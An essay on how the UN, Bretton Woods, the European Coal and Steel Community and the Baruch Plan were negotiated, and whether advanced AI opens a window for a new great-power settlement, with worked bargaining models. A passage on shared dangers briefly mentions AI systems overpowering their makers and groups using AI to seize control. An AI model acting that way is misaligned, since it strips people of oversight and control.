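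In 1940 and 1941 American planners mostly imagined the United States policing the world with Britain and its Commonwealth. Over the next two years they moved towards a worldwide organisation, partly because they doubted that the American public would support an exclusive club. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted "four policemen" (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) to put down aggression wherever it started. The historian Andrew Ehrhardt recounts in *Dumbarton Oaks* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2024) that Roosevelt saw the general assembly as a place for small countries to "blow off steam". Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, preferred regional councils, and Welles wanted regional bodies underneath a world council. Roosevelt and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, rejected the regional schemes because they thought Americans would never join something that looked like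 a Council of Europe.

Roosevelt had a preliminary draft by March 1943. In October the four powers publicly committed themselves, in the Moscow Declaration, to founding a general international organisation. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, the American draft had all the basic parts of the Charter by 29 December, eighteen months before the Charter was signed. It included a small executive council to deal with security, a veto for the big four, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court.

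British officials also did a good deal of planning for the Charter, which American accounts tend to treat as an American product. Van der Merwe and Hadshar are convinced by Ehrhardt's research that the British deliberately let Washington take the credit to keep the plan popular in the United States. Britain was in relative decline and had faced German domination of Europe twice in a generation. From about 1940, its planners saw a world organisation mainly as a way to commit the United States to Europe. Ikenberry's theory predicts that a weaker state will fear abandonment in this way, and that fear made Britain an unusually accommodating partner.

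### From Dumbarton Oaks to San Francisco

The negotiations opened on 21 August 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington. The Soviet government refused to negotiate with China as an equal, so the British and Americans held two sets of talks. According to the United Nations' *Preparatory Years*, they met the Soviet delegation until 28 September and the Chinese from 29 September to 7 October. By then there was little left to decide, and Ehrhardt finds that the Chinese added nothing of substance.

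The delegations arrived with quite different ideas. Soviet officials wanted a body that dealt only with security and had an international air force. Chinese officials also wanted an international air force, along with much stronger international law and an explicit statement that states and races were equal. Britain and the United States insisted that the body also do economic and social work, which many British thinkers considered the League's real success. The Soviet delegation eventually accepted this.

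The hardest question was whether a permanent member of the Security Council could vote on a dispute in which it was involved. The Soviet Union said it could. Britain disagreed and won over the Americans, who had leaned towards the Soviet view. The disagreement threatened to end the talks, and the three governments saved them by leaving the question open and publishing everything else on 9 October.

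At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached what they thought was an agreement on the veto. A permanent member could veto action by the council but could not stop the council from discussing a subject. Stalin had also asked for a separate seat in the assembly for each of the sixteen Soviet republics. The Americans replied by asking for seats for all the American states, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Founding of the United Nations*. Stalin settled for two extra seats, for Ukraine and Byelorussia.

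Fifty countries took part in the San Francisco conference, which ran from 25 April to 26 June 1945. The big four could block any amendment to their draft, and American intelligence was reading other delegations' cables. Ehrhardt concludes that the conference left the draft's basic structure virtually unchanged. The smaller states and the private groups that the State Department had invited won some concessions, including a human rights commission, a mention of education and a formal role for non-governmental organisations. The great powers gave way mostly where they had little to lose. When delegates proposed that the new World Court should have compulsory jurisdiction, the American secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, feared that the Senate would reject the whole Charter, and the conference let each state decide whether to accept the court's jurisdiction.

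Latin American governments wanted to be able to defend one another without waiting for the Security Council. Two Republicans on the American team, Senator Arthur Vandenberg and the lawyer John Foster Dulles, were especially active on Latin American questions, according to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*. As a result, the Charter gained Article 51, which recognises a right of collective self-defence. Four years later the founders of NATO used it as their legal basis, which probably few of the people who wrote the article had in mind.

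The timing was very lucky. Germany surrendered during the conference, so the allies were still fighting Japan together but no longer doubted that they would win. The first atomic test took place on 16 July, twenty days after the signing. Hardly any delegates knew about the bomb, and the Charter has no provision for it. A conference a year later would have had to deal with both the bomb and an open quarrel over eastern Europe.

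### What could have gone differently

Van der Merwe and Hadshar think the veto was close to inevitable. The big four controlled the drafting, the US Congress wanted a veto, and the Soviet Union would not have accepted less than the United States had. In 1945 governments also expected the UN to have serious military forces at its disposal, which made a veto over their use more important.

But one of their supporting claims, that Congress rejected the League because it lacked a veto, is mistaken. The League's council generally needed unanimity, so the United States would have had a veto. Senators objected most strongly to Article Ten, which committed members to defend each other's territory.

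*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024), a law article, disagrees, noting that officials debated whether there should be a veto at all, what it should cover and who should hold it. Welles wanted the use of force to require the agreement of three of the four policemen, so that none of them could alone block action against itself. Britain and China both proposed that a party to a dispute should lose its vote on it. But there is no sign that Stalin would have joined on those terms, and the US Senate might well have refused too. It seems that a veto over enforcement was necessary to have both the Soviet Union and the United States in the same organisation, but that nearly everything else about the veto was still negotiable.

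The list of veto holders was certainly open. Welles had left France out in 1942. Churchill wanted it in, apparently as a second European power to offset American influence. France then had to be persuaded to take the seat. A State Department record of the Dumbarton Oaks talks shows the negotiators reserving a place for France "in due course". In the same conversation, the Americans withdrew their suggestion of Brazil as a sixth permanent member because the British and Soviet delegations opposed it. The resulting arrangement, with a veto for France but not for Brazil, has lasted ever since. Any change to the Charter needs the approval of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones. Members have made only five amendments, all between 1965 and 1973 and all to fit a larger membership. This is an example of lock-in, in which a decision or distribution of power becomes very hard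 to reverse.

The scope of the veto remained unsettled almost to the end of the conference. On 1 June 1945 the Soviet ambassador told the other sponsors that it covered even the discussion of a dispute, Australia's delegates reported home (Forde and Evatt, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, 1945). President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, asked Harry Hopkins, a former Roosevelt aide whom Stalin trusted, to raise the matter in Moscow. Stalin gave way, and the conference got past what Time called its worst crisis. The permanent members could not veto discussion, but they could still veto a decision to investigate (The Spectator, 1945).

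The compromise had a loophole, because the sponsors had said in a statement on 7 June that the veto also applied to deciding whether a matter was procedural, and therefore exempt from the veto. A year later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, vetoed a resolution about Franco's Spain. According to Time's *U.N. Birthday*, the council ruled by eight votes to two that he could not do so, and Gromyko vetoed the ruling. Van der Merwe and Hadshar suspect that the Cold War would have led both superpowers to stretch the veto whatever the text said. They are probably right, but the sponsors' statement had made stretching it easy. The council later loosened the rule by treating a permanent member's abstention as consent.

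### Winning American consent

Wilson had negotiated the League without prominent Republicans. Roosevelt's officials were determined not to repeat this mistake and consulted members of Congress early. Hull took them a draft in 1943, two years before there was a treaty to ratify. In September the House voted 360 to 29 for a resolution by J. William Fulbright, a first-term Democrat, in favour of international machinery "with power adequate to establish and to maintain" peace. In November the Senate voted 85 to 5 for a similar one from Tom Connally, chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the United Nations*, the American position at Dumbarton Oaks incorporated what members of Congress said in these consultations.

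Roosevelt then put likely opponents on the negotiating team. Vandenberg had been a well-known isolationist until January 1945, when he gave the plans measured support. Two days later he joined other Republicans at a White House conference on foreign policy. Vandenberg and Connally were both delegates to San Francisco, along with the leaders of both parties on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a former Republican governor. Dulles, who had attacked the Dumbarton Oaks process as undemocratic a few months earlier, served as an adviser to the delegation and afterwards praised the Charter as "a people's document".

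The public campaign was the State Department's first on this scale. Haynes and Ignatieff, in *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*, trace it to a memo of 1 October 1944 by John Dickey, the department's head of public affairs. Dickey argued that people would form their opinions between Dumbarton Oaks and the final conference. He thought the department had to explain the issues before there was a treaty, because after that people could only be for or against it. The department had few speakers and did not want to appear to be lobbying Congress, so it worked through private groups such as churches, unions, chambers of commerce and the League of Women Voters. Officials filled some 500 speaking engagements in seven months, compared with 57 speeches in the first half of 1944. They also put a weekly programme on NBC radio and sent a short film to more than 16,000 cinemas.

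Van der Merwe and Hadshar, citing Stephen Schlesinger's history *Act of Creation*, say that the department sent an eight-page pamphlet to over 1.25 million people. Haynes and Ignatieff count about 2.1 million official publications of all kinds. The official history reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library mentions only 200,000 copies of the proposals, which may have been a first printing.

The campaign caused some embarrassment. MacLeish (1945), the assistant secretary of state responsible for publicity, denied any inclination to "sell" the proposals to the country in a February 1945 memo, *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (MacLeish)*. Senator Robert Taft, a Republican, called the campaign propaganda and suggested it was an illegal use of public money, though he never demanded an investigation.

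Haynes and Ignatieff believe the campaign made the difference between success and failure. Polls that van der Merwe and Hadshar take from Schlesinger show that the share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43% in December 1944 to 52% in February and 60% in March. Haynes and Ignatieff also found the 60% figure in State Department records, along with a poll in which 81% wanted the United States to join a world organisation with police power.

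This claim is too strong, because people can know about a proposal without supporting it, and there was no comparable country without a campaign to measure against. Congress had voted for the general idea by huge margins a year before the first pamphlet. Support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60% after Roosevelt's January address to 80% after Yalta, which suggests that news events moved opinion at least as much as leaflets did. The campaign more likely turned vague approval into support that senators would have found awkward to vote against. On 28 July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

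It also limited the government's own choices. Campbell (1973), in *Masquerade Peace*, argues that after Yalta American leaders thought abandoning their UN policy would be too politically damaging, because they would have had to tell the public that each great power was simply pursuing its own aims. They carried on with the conference while their trust in the Soviet Union was collapsing. But the commitment was weaker than it looked. Gowan, a critic of American policy, observes that by 1950 the Truman administration had demoted the UN to a secondary role without leaving it. The Senate's vote for membership could not guarantee that later presidents would care about the organisation.

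### Money and trade

In July 1944, a month before Dumbarton Oaks, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to write international monetary rules. During the Depression of the 1930s, many governments had devalued their currencies to make their exports cheaper and blocked imports to save foreign currency. Other countries did the same, and trade shrank for everyone. The delegates wanted stable exchange rates and a source of credit, so that countries temporarily short of foreign currency would not have to block imports.

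John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, proposed one of the two plans, a clearing union with its own unit of account, the bancor. A country that imported more than it exported would run an overdraft at the union, and a country with a surplus would build up a credit. Both would pay charges if their balances grew too large, so creditors as well as debtors would have a reason to reduce their imbalances. Britain expected to be a debtor, so the plan suited it. The United States was going to be the main creditor, and would have ended up lending some $23 billion if every other country had used its full overdraft.

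Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury proposed a fund instead. Each member would pay in a fixed amount of gold and its own currency, and members in difficulty could borrow from the pool. A creditor could then lose no more than it had paid in. White's original version limited the American share to about $2 billion.

The conference adopted White's design with concessions to Keynes. Members planned to contribute $8.8 billion to the International Monetary Fund, including $2.75 billion from the United States. They promised to keep their currencies within 1% of a declared value, but could change that value to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium" and could continue to restrict movements of capital. If the Fund ran short of a creditor's currency, other members could ration their purchases from that country. This clause, which the Fund never used, was what remained of Keynes's idea that creditors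 should adjust as well as debtors.

Voting followed the money. Every member had 250 votes plus one for each $100,000 of its contribution, which the agreement called its quota. The shares under the 1944 list work out as follows:

| | Quota | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,750 million | 250 + 27,500 = 27,750 | 28.0% |
| Britain | $1,300 million | 250 + 13,000 = 13,250 | 13.4% |
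| Soviet Union | $1,200 million | 250 + 12,000 = 12,250 | 12.4% |
| Panama | $0.5 million | 250 + 5 = 255 | 0.3% |

Changes to the quotas needed four-fifths of the votes, so any state with more than 20% could block them. Only the United States had that much, so it had a veto here too, but this one came from a formula. In principle, a state could lose its veto if its economy shrank or gain one if its economy grew, which is impossible in the Security Council. In practice, the quotas adjust slowly because the states that benefit from the existing ones have to agree to change them.

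Keynes lost most of the arguments because Britain needed American money. In December 1945 Britain accepted a loan of $3.75 billion from the United States, on condition that it soon let foreigners convert the pounds they earned into dollars. It did so in July 1947, but lost its reserves so quickly that it stopped after five weeks. The main European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958, fourteen years after the Bretton Woods conference. The United States was far enough ahead to write the rules it wanted, but it could not make a ruined Britain able to follow them. The Soviet Union signed the conference's final document but never ratified the agreements.

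The plan for trade was less successful. *Toward a World Conference on Trade and Employment* records that on 18 February 1946 the UN's Economic and Social Council called for a world conference and appointed nineteen countries to prepare it. In March 1948, in Havana, 53 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization that would have covered employment, investment, commodities and cartels as well as tariffs. American protectionists thought the charter went too far. Many business groups that favoured free trade also opposed it, because other governments had filled it with exceptions and it gave investors little protection. Truman sent it to Congress in 1949, but it never reached a vote, and his administration abandoned it in December 1950.

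The treaty to create an International Trade Organization tried to satisfy everyone and won too little support in the US Congress, so only a stopgap survived. In October 1947, while the larger talks were still going on, 23 countries had agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs on one another's goods under a General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which they expected the new organisation to absorb. Congress had already given the president authority to make such cuts, so the agreement needed no new vote. It had hardly any staff and no proper constitution, but it governed world trade until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

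### Rebuilding Europe and binding Germany

By 1947 it was clear that Bretton Woods loans would not be nearly enough. Western Europe was short of food, coal and the dollars to buy them. On 5 June George Marshall, now secretary of state, offered American help on condition that the Europeans draw up a joint programme. The offer was open to the Soviet Union, whose foreign minister came to Paris to discuss it and then walked out. Stalin also made Czechoslovakia withdraw its acceptance. Sixteen countries took part. The Republican-controlled Congress approved the plan in the spring of 1948, after the communist takeover in Prague had frightened many of its members.

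The United States spent about $13 billion on the Marshall Plan over nearly four years, roughly 1% of its national income each year. Economic historians disagree about how much growth the aid produced, since it equalled only a few per cent of the recipients' own income. The conditions may have mattered more than the money. European governments had to discuss each other's plans, lower trade barriers among themselves and set up a permanent organisation to do it. The United States was paying weaker states to cooperate with each other, even though its own exporters would have sold more in the short term to a Europe that stayed divided and discriminated less against dollar goods.

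Europe needed German coal and steel to recover, but Germany had invaded France three times in seventy years. At first the Allies capped German steel production and put the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, under an international authority that supervised only Germany. By 1950 the United States wanted to raise the cap, and the French could see they would soon lose their hold over German industry.

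On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under one shared authority, open to other countries. Six countries signed a treaty in April 1951. The High Authority took no instructions from governments and could fine companies, forbid subsidies and share out supplies in a shortage. A court heard appeals. France gained lasting access to German coal and could monitor the industry that would have to supply any German rearmament. West Germany, which was not yet fully sovereign, got rid of one-sided controls and took part as an equal.

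The European Coal and Steel Community solved a commitment problem. Germany was weak in 1950 but likely to be strong by 1960, so France had little reason to trust its promises to behave well. While France still had something to trade, it gave up control of its own coal and steel industries in exchange for a say over Germany's that would last after Germany recovered. The American army in Germany made the bargain much safer for France, and it is doubtful that the six member states could have reached it on their own.

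### The Baruch Plan

All these agreements divided up things that governments understood, such as votes, loans and coal. The Baruch Plan was a failed attempt to deal with a new technology that had both civilian and military uses, and in which one state had a lead it expected to lose. It is therefore the closest precedent for an agreement on advanced AI.

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer doing much of the thinking, published a plan for an international authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license safer uses to national governments. The committee doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes. Under its plan, only the authority could lawfully run plants that made bomb material, so any national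 plant of that kind would be proof of a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the ones on its soil would still need perhaps a year to build bombs, which would give other governments time to respond.

Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Truman had chosen, presented the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch had added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Nobody gave a date for this, and the US government would judge each stage for itself.

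Gromyko answered five days later by proposing the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Soviet officials had several reasons to dislike Baruch's version. It would have frozen their bomb programme and let foreigners survey their mines and factories while the Americans kept their weapons. They expected to lose most votes in the authority, because many more UN members sided with the United States. Both governments had insisted on a veto in the UN a year before, and Baruch was now asking the Soviets to give it up on atomic matters.

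American behaviour did not help. The US Navy tested two bombs at Bikini atoll that July, within six weeks of Baruch's speech. On 1 August Truman signed a law that barred his officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved its report, which contained the main American proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that a Soviet veto defeated the plan, but there was no veto in the commission. The veto came in the Security Council in June 1948, and it had always been likely there. The commission's vote achieved little because the plan needed Soviet consent, which Baruch had not won.

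The United States could have offered better terms, but whether they would have worked depends mostly on Stalin. It could have stopped making bombs during the talks, or set dates for giving them up. Acheson thought the attack on the veto was a mistake, since a great power that broke the agreement would face either war or no penalty, whatever the voting rules were. Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had suggested in September 1945 that the United States approach Moscow privately instead of through a large public body. In 1947 Soviet officials made a small concession, offering periodic inspection of declared plants, but American officials thought this was far too weak.

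The evidence against is stronger. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949. Nothing in this record suggests that any promise an American president could make would have stopped him. Truman would also have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to give up a monopoly that most Americans wanted to keep. A smaller agreement, perhaps on testing, might have had a better chance, but neither government tried for one in 1946.

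Better drafting could not have solved the problem of who would go first. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, it would reveal targets to the United States while only the United States had the bomb, and the United States could not disarm first without trusting a closed country to leave a hidden bomb programme unfinished. Smaller matched steps could have reduced the risk to each side, but they would have taken years, and the Soviet Union was less than three years from having its own bomb.

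## Why might advanced AI open a window for a new settlement?

When the United States offered to share control of atomic energy in 1946, it had already built the bomb, and both sides knew roughly what each would be giving up. A bargain over advanced AI could come earlier, while no government knows which country will end up ahead. Some researchers therefore think the next few years could be a limited window for a settlement that was not possible before and will not be later. They also point to the size of the gains, the dangers that every country faces, the questions that no treaty yet covers, and the help AI might give to negotiators. The argument from uncertainty about who will lead is the most developed, and is partly quantitative.

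### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Moorhouse 2026), a Forethought paper, compares a deal between great powers to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to divide future resources while either could still win a decisive strategic advantage, but a state that already had the advantage would have little reason to share.

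In Moorhouse's example, two powers each have 10 units of resources today. If they race, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner ends up with 10,000 units while the loser falls to 1. If they agree on an even split, each is certain to get 5,000.

Whether the split is better depends on how much a government values extra resources. Moorhouse assumes logarithmic utility, under which every tenfold increase is worth the same, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale 1 unit scores 0 and 10,000 units score 4. A power whose chance of winning is *p* expects a score of 4*p*, which is as good as a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units. At even odds that is 10², or 100 units, so both powers would much rather have the 5,000 from the split.

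Both countries still gain from the deal when the odds are quite lopsided. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China 30%, the race is worth 10^2.8, or about 631 units, to the United States and 10^1.2, or about 16, to China. Together they need only 647 of the 10,000 units to do as well as they would by racing. They can divide the remaining 9,353, which Moorhouse calls the surplus, however they like.

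| Chance that the United States wins | Value of the race to the United States | Value of the race to China | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The stronger power will refuse an even split once the race is worth more than 5,000 units to it, which happens when its chance of winning exceeds about 92% (the logarithm of 5,000, about 3.7, divided by 4). The same holds for China, so both would accept an even split only if the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but the favourite takes nearly everything. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would want at least 91% of the total.

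In Moorhouse's model, a state accepts limits because it might turn out to be the loser. He compares this to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment associated with the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it, and so have a reason to make the rules fair. The mechanism behind the settlements of 1919 and 1945 was different, because the United States already knew it was the strongest state. Ikenberry explains its restraint by arguing that a leader expects its lead to shrink.

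The veil is only partial, as Moorhouse says, because governments know a good deal about their own strength. Figures collected by He and colleagues show that the comparison depends heavily on the measure. In 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces and China spent $314 billion, and the American economy was about 50% larger at market exchange rates. After adjusting for prices, however, China has had the larger economy since 2017. The American position looks stronger in AI itself. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that a few firms in a few countries control the main bottlenecks in advanced AI, and that American export controls have restricted other countries' access to the necessary chips. Even odds probably overstate China's chances, but the model's conclusion would hold even if China's chance were only 10%.

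### How much depends on aversion to risk

The gain in Moorhouse's example comes entirely from the powers' dislike of risk. It disappears if governments value every unit equally, which economists call linear utility. At even odds, the race is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 units to each power, slightly more than the even split. At 70 to 30, it is worth 7,000.3 units to one and 3,000.7 to the other. In both cases the powers would together want 10,001 units from a deal that has only 10,000 to divide, so no division could satisfy both.

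Milder risk aversion gives a result in between. With square-root utility, which Moorhouse uses in a separate example, 10,000 units are worth 100 times as much as 1 unit.

| How a power values resources | Value of the race at even odds | Odds at which an even split suits both |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | About 8% to 92% |
| Square root | About 2,550 | About 30% to 70% |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | None |

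If racing destroyed something of value, even powers with linear utility would gain from a deal. But this is the ordinary argument for peace, and it applies equally when everyone knows who is stronger.

It is hard to say which row describes real governments. Doubling a rich country's wealth again would help its citizens only so much, and a government that lost nearly everything would probably fall, so governments have reason to be cautious. But many governments also want to be stronger than their rivals, and half of everything may look like a poor result to them. A ruler who would lose office under a peaceful compromise might also prefer to gamble. Governments probably fit the logarithmic row better when they think about wealth than when they think about power, and a decisive strategic advantage is mostly about power.

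A treaty that simply froze both countries at their present 10 units would fail even with logarithmic utility, because the race is worth 100 units to each of them. Unless the powers also fear the technology itself, they would need a treaty that shares future growth.

Moorhouse also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and their combined demands would exceed the total available. Overconfidence like this is common. He and his colleagues note that before the First World War many people believed new weapons favoured whoever struck first, when those weapons actually favoured the defender.

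### Whether to sign early

Moorhouse argues that both sides should want a deal as soon as possible, even when one of them is already ahead. Suppose America's chance of winning is 70% today, and next year's evidence is equally likely to move it to 90% or to 50%. The average is still 70%, because if both sides expected the odds to move in one direction, they would already have adjusted their estimate. The surplus from a deal is 9,353 today. Next year it will be either 6,016 or 9,800, an average of 7,908. Waiting therefore lowers the expected surplus, because a move to 90% would reduce it by more than a move to 50% would raise it.

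The stronger side still has some reason to wait, because waiting tends to improve its bargaining position. If the two sides always shared the surplus equally, the United States would get about 5,300 units by settling now and either about 7,000 or 5,000 by waiting, so it would rather wait. But China could offer it 6,000 now and keep 4,000, and with logarithmic utility both would be better off than if they waited. The weaker side can thus get the stronger one to sign early by offering it a larger share, at least if someone can enforce the deal once one side is able to break it.

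The main argument against signing early is that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough. Moorhouse takes this seriously. He worries that signatories might later realise they had reasoned poorly even given what they knew at the time. This differs from regretting insurance you never needed, which is no reason to forbid the contract. The law stops children from taking on debt to protect them from this kind of poor reasoning. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, during hyperinflation, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

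He proposes several safeguards:

- Only parties who can show that they understand a deal may sign it.
- A court, or an AI model that the parties choose in advance, can cancel a deal if it finds that one side badly misjudged the terms.
- Nobody may commit more than a fixed part of their future resources, perhaps 10%.
- A deal may settle who owns resources without settling how they use them, and other rules may forbid harmful uses such as building weapons.

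Moorhouse designed these mostly for private individuals, and some of them do not suit governments. The United States, for example, is unlikely to agree to take an examination before it signs a treaty. A cap is more practical, and so is an expiry date, which he discusses separately. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But a short treaty would lose much of the benefit of signing early, because the members would renegotiate knowing who had become stronger, and they might race to be in a better position when it expired. A 10% cap limits the damage from a foolish deal, but it has a similar problem because it leaves most of the gains to the winner of the race.

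He concludes that some early deals with safeguards would be much better than none, and that deals between great powers look the most valuable but the hardest to arrange. This seems right but incomplete. A government that signed away half of its country's future would be binding people who had no say, and a democracy might well repudiate the deal at the next election.

### Large gains and common dangers

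Advanced AI could bring very large gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI systems did as much research as people, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if existing trends continued, roughly tenfold from greater efficiency and 2.5-fold from more computing power. The paper forecasts that this would produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, although fields that need slow experiments would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

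A bigger prize should make sharing easier. On the logarithmic scale, going from 10 units to 5,000 adds 2.7 points, while going from 5,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.3. If the winner of Moorhouse's race got a million units instead of 10,000, each power, with even odds of winning, would accept as little as 0.1% of the total, compared with 1% before. With linear utility, each would still want half, however large the total was. The argument from large gains is therefore not really separate from the argument about risk.

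Countries with different attitudes to risk could also trade with each other. Moorhouse imagines two people, one cautious and one indifferent to risk, who will each have 100 units if there is a boom and 10 if there is not, with equal chances. The cautious person agrees to give the other 30 units in a boom and receive 8 if there is none. The trade raises the other person's average outcome from 55 units to 66, and improves the cautious person's prospects from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5. A country that feared AI would destroy its export industries might make a similar trade, giving up some of its gains from a possible boom in return for a guaranteed minimum.

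Shared dangers give governments a more familiar reason to cooperate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists engineered diseases, drone swarms, AI systems that overpower the people who made them, and small groups that use AI to seize control. An AI that nobody could control would threaten the Chinese Communist Party as much as the US government. But a drone swarm mostly threatens people who do not own it, so the states best able to build one have the least reason to ban it.

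A UN expert called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013. States took up the subject the next year under a treaty on conventional weapons, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman finds that progress has been halting at best, and that the more capable states were of using such weapons, the less willing they were to accept even non-binding commitments. By contrast, support seems to be growing for keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, where an accident could also destroy the state that owns the weapons. Chesterman also notes that by mid-2026, governments were taking uncontrollable AI more seriously because of fears about cybersecurity after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview.

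Agreements on these dangers alone would still not amount to a liberal order, any more than the arms-control treaties of the Cold War did.

### Questions without rules, and AI as a negotiator

Old rules are hard to change because someone benefits from them, as France does from its veto in the Security Council. Advanced AI will raise some questions in which few people yet have a financial interest, such as who may collect sunlight in space, or what legal rights a digital mind would have if it deserved moral consideration. Such interests can develop quickly. Moorhouse gives the example of radio frequencies, which nobody could own in the early twentieth century. People treated the first serious proposal to auction them as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions.

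The Outer Space Treaty is perhaps the best precedent for a deal between rivals who did not know who would win. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, while both still hoped to get there first. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to territory in space. But the deal was modest, and it left unclear whether companies could own resources they extracted in space, a question that had little practical importance in 1967.

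Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, has described AI as a similar "blank sheet for global norms". In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of Harding's book and two others, Chesterman (2025) replies that neither space nor AI was ever truly blank. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, he argues that AI mostly speeds up activities that the law already covers. There are gaps, such as maritime rules that define a ship as a "manned" vessel, but legislatures can amend these without rethinking government. Human rights law and product liability can deal with much of the rest. Chesterman is persuasive about the AI of 2026. States negotiating over automated armies would also be arguing within an old body of law, with old interests at stake. The argument that missing rules create an opening for a settlement works best for space resources and digital minds, but these are probably too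 remote from most governments' concerns to bring them to a conference.

AI might also make agreements easier to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for forecasting, advice and deal-making now, so that they are ready when negotiators need them. Moorhouse suggests that an AI model could act as a neutral judge. The parties would choose a model from a developer they both trust, test it for fairness, and agree on the exact question and when to ask it. Other systems might be able to check that a country is keeping its promises without revealing its secrets.

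It is hard to find a developer both sides trust, because the most likely candidates are companies in the rival countries. The tools will also be most useful once AI is very capable, but by then the odds may be far from even, and the stronger state will probably have better negotiating tools too. AI could greatly speed up the paperwork for a large treaty, which matters if time is short, but it is unlikely to persuade a government to want one.

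### The hopes for aviation

People have previously expected a new technology to force states into a new world order. Chesterman, drawing on the historian Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, gives the example of British and American internationalists in the 1930s, who thought the aeroplane would do this. They expected airlines to tie countries together through trade and travel, and an international air force to stop aggressors. In February 1933 *The Economist* judged the case for international control of aviation "overwhelming", because flying was by nature supranational. H. G. Wells spread the idea in his novel *The Shape of Things to Come*. Interest peaked during the Second World War, and in 1944 the American Society of International Law debated the merits of an international air force in detail.

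By the time the great powers met at Dumbarton Oaks a few months later, enthusiasm had faded. They settled on national contingents that members would make available to the Security Council. Article 43 of the UN Charter commits members to negotiate the details "as soon as possible", but more than eighty years later they have concluded no agreements. The committee of military officers meant to advise the council still meets, but it has had no formal agenda items since 1948, when it reported that it could not finish its work. Similar hopes for atomic energy were disappointed after the Baruch Plan failed. In both fields, states eventually accepted international bodies that set standards or carry out inspections, but kept control of the weapons.

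One reason is that many of the plans were less international than they sounded. They often put the air force of the proposer's own country under an international flag, and *The Economist* was wary of French ambitions in particular. Some plans also drew on the use of aircraft to control colonies. But the larger problem was that the features that made bombers seem to need shared control also made each government want to keep its own. States did cooperate on civil flights, because an airliner that crosses a border needs the same signals and safety rules on both sides.

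This history also counts against Moorhouse's argument. In the early 1930s the European powers did not know who would win an air war, and they greatly feared one. A disarmament conference in Geneva discussed abolishing bombers, but Germany walked out in October 1933 and the talks failed. Uncertainty and fear did not lead the powers to insure one another. The analogy is imperfect, since losing is so terrible in Moorhouse's model because one state could become permanently dominant, and no one expected aircraft to make that possible.

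### Whether a window needs a disaster

Chesterman writes that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". His examples are the two world wars; the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency; and the gas attacks at Ypres and Passchendaele, which led to the taboo against chemical weapons. Governments still struggle to act on climate change, a slow crisis, despite fairly clear scientific agreement. Chesterman thinks AI is harder to act on because it moves quickly and there is no consensus about the problem.

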